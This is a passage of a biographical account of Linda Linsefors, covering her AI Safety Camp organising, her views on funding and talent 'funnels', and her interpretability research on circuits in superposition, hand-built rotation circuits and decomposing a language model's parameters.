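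But Linsefors did not organise AISC6, and that edition had established mentors, so Bushnaq's experience is good evidence for the camp as an institution but weaker evidence for the format she ran. He had looked only briefly at the AISC9 projects, but they seemed to him no worse on average than those of his own year, which surprised him given who had proposed them.

Ryan Kidd, a director of MATS, preferred to see the programmes as parts of a pipeline. In his view, people first learn about AI safety and then become able to do useful work on it, and funders should judge each programme by how well it moves people through these stages. Linsefors rejected this and every other "funnel" model she had seen. She replied that real careers were less linear, and that the diagrams made different programmes look like better and worse versions of the same thing. For example, one person had led a project at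 AISC8 and then joined someone else's team at AISC9. Linsefors saw this as lending expertise to a project that could use it, whereas a funnel model would make it look like a step backwards.

She had no alternative model and suspected that any equally tidy one would be just as bad. Kidd wanted the pipeline to help funders divide money between programmes, and her position leaves them without much of a method for doing so. The camp's organisers also used similar language themselves when they appealed for money for AISC11, calling the camp "part incubator and part talent funnel".

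Linsefors and Kidd agreed on the value of training research leads. Kidd thought that the field was short of people able to lead research, and that Arb should have counted the leads whom programmes like the camp had trained. Linsefors replied that she was very proud of this part of the camp's work.

### One dominant funder

Linsefors was also uneasy about how the field as a whole was funded. In 2024 she wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that she had heard Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder, had promised a grant to an AI safety project. When the Survival and Flourishing Fund then promised the project money too, the story went, Open Philanthropy cut its own grant by the same amount. She did not think this was acceptable.

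Someone involved in the project told her she had the order of events wrong. Open Philanthropy was still considering the application when the other fund gave the project $200,000. Open Philanthropy then agreed to cover the rest of the project's lower budget. Linsefors published the correction, acknowledged that Open Philanthropy had broken no promise, and apologised. She said she had been too quick partly because she worried about AI safety having one overwhelmingly dominant donor.

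The corrected version partly supports that worry. The person from the project pointed out that Open Philanthropy now had $200,000 more for its other priorities, while the smaller fund could in effect no longer spend that money on its own priorities. Linsefors still thought this was a poor way to encourage other funders, but she did not blame Open Philanthropy for being so dominant.

### Handing over

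According to the December 2024 appeal for AISC11, Linsefors would take a break from organising and stay on as an adviser. Ellen and Kralisch needed at least $40,000 to run a full edition with 25 projects. With $70,000, they could pay a third organiser to take over her tasks and support 35 projects. In *Theory of Change for AI Safety Camp*, published a month later, Linsefors explained that she got restless when she ran the same thing too many times and that she had other things she wanted to do. She recommended Kralisch as a good replacement, but thought a camp of this size needed three people to run it.

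AISC10 ended in April 2025, and AISC11 went ahead without Linsefors as an organiser. Her forum profile includes someone else's March 2025 announcement of a "Minimal AI Safety Unconference", so she probably helped with that event. By early 2026 Ellen and Kralisch were raising money for a twelfth camp and were the contacts for donors. It is unclear whether Linsefors was still advising them or helped run any other event that year.

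## Research on how neural networks compute, 2025 and 2026

As her work on the camp ended, Linsefors moved into mechanistic interpretability, the study of the procedures a trained neural network uses to produce its outputs. Training creates these procedures, without anyone writing them, by adjusting millions or billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, until the outputs are good. To find out what the numbers do, many researchers look for circuits, parts of a network that each carry out one identifiable computation.

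Her main collaborator was Lucius Bushnaq, who credited the camp with bringing him into AI safety. By 2026 he was at the interpretability company Goodfire. Linsefors and Bushnaq wanted to know how many separate circuits fit into a network of a given size. If the number is very large, understanding a whole network may be impractical.

### Storing features and computing with them

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as whether a text is in French. Networks seem to represent more features than they have neurons by spreading each feature over many neurons, which researchers call superposition. This is possible because a space with $D$ dimensions, one per neuron, has only $D$ directions at exact right angles to each other but vastly more that are nearly at right angles. Features that share neurons interfere with each other, but only slightly if few are present at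 once. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, point out that researchers have mostly studied superposition in idealised settings, where features are unrelated to each other and rarely active.

Linsefors had already estimated the interference in *Some costs of superposition*, a short post dated March 2024 on GreaterWrong, another site for reading LessWrong. In a reply collected in *All of Linda Linsefors's Comments + Replies*, apparently about this post, she agreed that in one small example her formula allowed only 2.7 active features where 100 should have been fine. She called the mathematics "super hand-wavey" and said she had treated a worst-case bound as the typical case. The formula is therefore a better guide to how storage grows with network size than to exact numbers.

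A neural network must compute with features as well as store them. Linsefors and Bushnaq use the term "computation in superposition" to mean that a network performs more computations on such features than it has neurons, over several layers. This is much harder than storing the features.

### Many small circuits in one network

In October 2024, the post *Circuits in Superposition* sketched a way to compress many small networks into one large one. In a comment that was probably about this sketch, Linsefors wrote that she got the same noise for one layer, but that the noise grew too much from layer to layer. Bushnaq had suggested a different arrangement that seemed to work. Linsefors and Bushnaq published it in June 2025 as *Circuits in Superposition 2*, which acknowledges that the earlier error calculations for several layers were wrong.

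Suppose there are $T$ small circuits, each with $d$ neurons per layer, and one large network with $D$ neurons per layer. If $Td$ is at most $D$, each circuit can have its own neurons and superposition is unnecessary. The interesting case is when $Td$ is larger than $D$, so the circuits have to share neurons, but only $z$ circuits are active on any one input.

The new arrangement copies each circuit neuron onto $S$ neurons of the large network and recovers its value by averaging the copies. It divides the large network's neurons into $d$ groups and puts the first neuron of every circuit in the first group, the second in the second group and so on, so that a circuit never interferes with itself. Within a group, the copies sit at regular intervals, chosen by a rule about prime factors so that any two circuits share at most one neuron. An active circuit can therefore interfere with only one of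 the $S$ copies of another circuit's neuron. Linsefors and Bushnaq also reshuffle the positions at every layer, because otherwise the same circuits would keep interfering with each other. They noticed the need for this only when they implemented the method.

In the first layer, the only error comes from active circuits spilling over into others that share their neurons. For an inactive circuit, the typical size is $\sqrt{zd/D}$. The trouble starts in the second layer. An inactive circuit's activity is close to zero, but its weights are still built into the network, so they act on whatever noise it has picked up and pass some back to the active circuits. There are $T$ circuits doing this, and together they multiply the noise by about $\sqrt{Td/D}$. The error in an active circuit at the second layer is then roughly

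$$\sqrt{\frac{Td}{D}}\times\sqrt{\frac{zd}{D}}=\sqrt{\frac{zTd^2}{D^2}}$$

Each further layer adds a similar amount of new noise to the active circuits. The ReLU, a standard operation that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, keeps the noise from multiplying at every step. If an inactive circuit's neurons are far enough below zero, a small disturbance leaves them negative, and the ReLU sets them to zero. Noise can then pass only through neurons that an active circuit has switched on.

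Requiring even the worst errors to stay small gives a limit on the number of circuits. For comparison, the second formula gives the number of $d$-dimensional features that the network could merely store, based on Linsefors's 2024 estimate:

$$T_{\text{compute}}\sim\frac{D^2}{z^2d^2}\qquad\qquad T_{\text{store}}\sim\frac{1}{d}\,e^{D/(8zd)}$$

Both leave out constant factors, and the first also leaves out logarithms. Doubling the network's width quadruples the number of circuits, whereas storage grows exponentially with width. The limit on circuits makes sense if one counts weights. A layer of the large network has about $D^2$ weights and a layer of a small circuit has $d^2$, so with one circuit active, the formula means that the circuits cannot have more weights in total than the network that contains them.

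Linsefors expects any network that computes in superposition over several layers to connect each circuit to only a small share of its neurons, since every connection that carries signal also carries noise. She had some very preliminary evidence for this from toy networks with a single computing layer, where the circuits connected sparsely only when she added noise to the inputs to imitate what a later layer would receive. But she thought she had probably trained the networks with the wrong measure of error, the average squared error, which does not prevent two circuits from being placed on top of each other.

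Later work supports her suspicion about the error measure. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, trained a network with 50 neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 inputs. With squared error, the network learned half the inputs perfectly and ignored the rest. With the fourth power of the error, which gives large errors more weight, it learned all 100 about equally well and used only five to seven neurons for each. Every power above two that they tried had the same effect, as Linsefors pointed out in a comment when someone singled out the fourth power.

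The connections were sparse, as she predicted, but not quite for the reason she gave. This network had one layer and no added noise, so it had no accumulated noise to filter out. Sparse connections may therefore have more than one cause, and finding them in a real network wouldn't show that her explanation is correct.

### Rotations by hand

Linsefors and Bushnaq tested the construction later in 2025 in *Rotations in Superposition*. They set the weights by hand instead of training a network, so they knew exactly what each circuit should output.

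Each circuit takes an arrow in two dimensions and turns it by a fixed angle, chosen at random for that circuit, five times in a row. A plain rotation would turn any noise along with the arrow and never remove it. They therefore made the rotation conditional on an "on-indicator" $\alpha$, which is 1 for an active circuit and 0 for an inactive one. Every layer cleans up the indicator with two ReLUs:

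$$\alpha_{\text{new}}=\mathrm{ReLU}(2\alpha-0.5)-\mathrm{ReLU}(2\alpha-1.5)$$

Anything below 0.25 becomes 0 and anything above 0.75 becomes 1. The arrow and the indicator need two neurons each, so $d=4$.

They also had to correct the theory, which had assumed that the weights of different circuits were unrelated, because these circuits all contain the same on-and-off mechanism. The new version embeds the circuits' average weights separately from each circuit's differences from that average.

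The large network had $D=1000$ neurons per layer, enough for $1000/4=250$ circuits if each used its own neurons. The formula $D^2/d^2$, with $d=4$, gives 62,500 circuits. Linsefors and Bushnaq found it "already pretty hard" to fit in about 500. Their main test used 557, the most their method of allocating neurons allowed with six copies of each circuit neuron.

With one circuit active at a time, the average circuit did better than guessing on four of the five rotations, and all 557 circuits did so on the first two. With two active, the first rotation was the only one on which all 557 did better than guessing. With three active, at least one circuit did no better than guessing even on the first rotation.

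A small calculation suggests why a second active circuit matters so much. With six copies, one active neighbour shifts an inactive circuit's indicator by about 1/6, or 0.17, which the next layer removes. Two can shift it by 0.33, above the threshold of 0.25. The inactive circuit then begins to switch on and disturbs its neighbours, which may switch on too. The authors call this runaway process a "seizure", a term they got from a reader. Their error formula doesn't cover seizures because it assumes inactive circuits stay off. For one active circuit, the formula gives an average squared error of about 0.03 after five rotations, but in the experiment the error had reached at least 1, no better than guessing.

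This doesn't refute the limit of $D^2/d^2$, which describes how capacity grows in very wide networks and says little about any particular width. The number of copies is one of the things it leaves out. Linsefors had a proof, which she first got from the free version of ChatGPT, that if no two circuits share more than one neuron in a group, then

$$T\le\frac{(D/d)(D/d-1)}{S(S-1)}$$

For 1,000 neurons and six copies, this is 2,075, so even a perfect allocation would fall far short of 62,500. Fewer copies would leave room for more circuits but make each overlap more harmful.

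One reader objected that noise had switched on inactive circuits in the new experiment, which the earlier post had assumed would never happen. The reader asked how many circuits would fit if the design had to prevent this, and suggested giving more neurons to the indicators or recording at the start which circuits were active. Linsefors replied that false activations happen only when the errors get large enough, which a sufficiently large network should avoid. She agreed that a record made at the start would work for these rotations, but she wanted a general method. She added that in a real network, which circuits are needed later probably depends on what earlier layers compute.

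She added that the theory did work when $T(d/D)^2$ was below 0.004, but that the networks she could run on her laptop then had little room for superposition. Her numbers show how little. At a width of 1,000, the condition becomes

$$T<0.004\times 62{,}500=250$$

which is exactly the number of circuits that fit without any sharing. If the same threshold held at a width of 10,000, it would allow 25,000 circuits, ten times as many as separate neurons could hold. So her reply is consistent with the theory, but the experiment didn't test it at a size where superposition would clearly pay off.

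The reader accepted that the method could work in the limit and then devised a different one, "ping pong" superposition, which has no error when exactly one circuit is active.

Independent circuits use a lot of a network's resources, which raises the question of how language models memorise so many facts. Linsefors and Bushnaq speculated that many facts share circuitry. "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" and "the capital of France is Paris" have the same answer, so a model could look both up with the same neurons. There might then be not many more independent circuits than neurons, which would make it easier to understand a whole model.

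### Taking a language model apart

Linsefors's next publication took the opposite approach to the rotation experiment, which had packed known circuits together. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to split a trained language model's weights into the parts that perform its computations. Linsefors is one of its eight authors. The paper is dated April 2026, and Goodfire's web version followed on 5 May.

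A layer's weights form a matrix, a grid of numbers. The method writes each matrix as a sum of very simple matrices called subcomponents, each of which responds to one pattern in its input and writes one pattern to its output. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, so the method can in principle separate mechanisms that are in superposition. For each word or word fragment the model processes, a second neural network gives every subcomponent a score $g$ between 0 and 1. A score of 1 means the subcomponent is needed there, and 0 means removing it should make no difference.

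Those scores need checking, because one could invent a separate set of weights for every text, call only that set important and reproduce all the outputs without learning anything about the model. To rule this out, the method removes unimportant subcomponents in many combinations, wholly or partly, and requires the output to stay about the same each time. The version in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) chose the removals at random, and its developers tested it mainly on toy models. The new method adds an adversary, an optimiser that searches for the removals that change the output most.

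The adversary can be too strong. As in the work on circuits in superposition, inactive circuits each add a little noise, and most of it cancels out because some is positive and some negative. An adversary that could choose different removals for each text could remove only the circuits with negative noise, leaving the positive noise to add up. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore made the adversary use the same removals for a whole batch of texts when they evaluated the method.

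The researchers applied the method to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Of 38,912 available subcomponents, the method used 9,972, and on average only 205 of them mattered at any one position in a text. Many had a recognisable role, such as responding to forms of the verb "to be". When the researchers varied the number available from half to four times the original, the number used hardly changed. With transcoders, an established alternative that trains a simpler substitute for parts of a model, the number used grew almost in proportion to the number available. The researchers also changed how the model predicts emoticons by manually editing a single subcomponent.

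The 9,972 subcomponents are fewer than the 12,288 neurons in the model's non-attention layers. This is weak evidence for the guess that models don't contain many more circuits than neurons, since one circuit may need several subcomponents and the method may have merged or missed some.

The decomposition also loses much of the model's performance. When Bushnaq and colleagues ran the model on only the subcomponents marked as important, it predicted text about as well as the original had after 8 to 12% of its training. It withstood 20 steps of the adversary's search fairly well, but after 320 steps its output bore almost no relation to the original model's. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know how much resistance a good decomposition needs, though they think theirs should have more. Their diagrams show how subcomponents influence each other but don't fully explain what the model computes.

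### What Linsefors contributed

According to the paper's contributions statement, Linsefors contributed to three parts of the method. Bushnaq conceived the adversarial loss, the part of the training objective that uses the adversary, "with some input from" her. He also conceived the frequency-minimality loss, based on his own experiments and on discussions with her and outside collaborators. She came up with the third, a "sign exception" in a gradient estimator, after Bushnaq noticed a problem with the previous version. The statement doesn't mention her under the experiments, the analysis or the writing.

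The frequency-minimality loss discourages subcomponents that do several unrelated jobs. Counting how often subcomponents are important isn't enough, because one that does two jobs at different times counts no more than two that do one job each. The new loss therefore gives a subcomponent that is fully important at $n$ positions a penalty proportional to $n\log_2(1+n)$, which grows faster than $n$. Splitting the work lowers the total penalty, from about 4,480 units for one subcomponent important at 500 positions to about 3,990 for two important at 250 each. Bushnaq and colleagues illustrate the need for this with the reader's ping pong design, which fits 64 circuits into layers of width 21. Eight of its circuits can add up to a single subcomponent, and without the extra loss nothing would favor separating them.

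The sign exception solves a narrower problem, which is that a subcomponent wrongly marked as unimportant could stay that way permanently. The network that scores the subcomponents produces an unbounded number $x$, then clips it to between 0 and 1 to get $g$. Training adjusts $x$ using the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as $x$ changes. When $x$ is below 0, a small change in $x$ leaves $g$ at 0, so the gradient is 0.

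A straight-through estimator gets round this by pretending, only when calculating the gradient, that the flat stretch has a slight slope. Used in both directions, it creates a new problem. Whenever the loss favours a lower score, training keeps pushing $x$ further below 0, although $g$ is already 0 and cannot fall any more. With the exception, the estimator lets through only negative gradients, which are the ones that raise $x$:

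$$\frac{\partial \mathcal L}{\partial x}=0.01\times\min\left(0,\frac{\partial \mathcal L}{\partial g}\right)\qquad\text{for }x\le 0$$

Here $\mathcal L$ is the loss. A subcomponent can therefore come back into use, but its raw score cannot keep falling indefinitely. This is a small contribution to making the method train properly, and the statement gives no estimate of how much difference it made by itself.

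### Independent, with a grant

The paper lists Linsefors as independent, while her co-authors were at Goodfire or MATS. According to the paper, a grant from Coefficient Giving supported her during the project. The same funder, then called Open Philanthropy, had supported the June 2025 post, and Coefficient Giving and Goodfire supported the work on rotations. Her research thus depended largely on the funder whose dominance of the field had worried her in 2024. It is unclear how large the grant was or whether one grant covered all three projects.

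Linsefors has said that one person's guidance led to one of her grants, which she did not name. She got to know that person by moving from Sweden to London and joining a group house of effective altruists. She said this in reply to people who thought networking was not a serious obstacle. She also said she no longer needed the main effective altruism conferences for contacts, but had worried about getting into ILIAD, an alignment conference that mattered for her work.

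By September 2026, Linsefors's recent comments on LessWrong covered much more than interpretability. In one, she proposed a fund to help people sue OpenAI and other leading laboratories when the laboratories' models hack someone. In another, she argued that well-meaning people often do harm because they underestimate their own power. One of her examples was an AI safety researcher who publishes a way to make AI more capable because they think it is too obvious to matter. It is unclear whether she published any further research that year.
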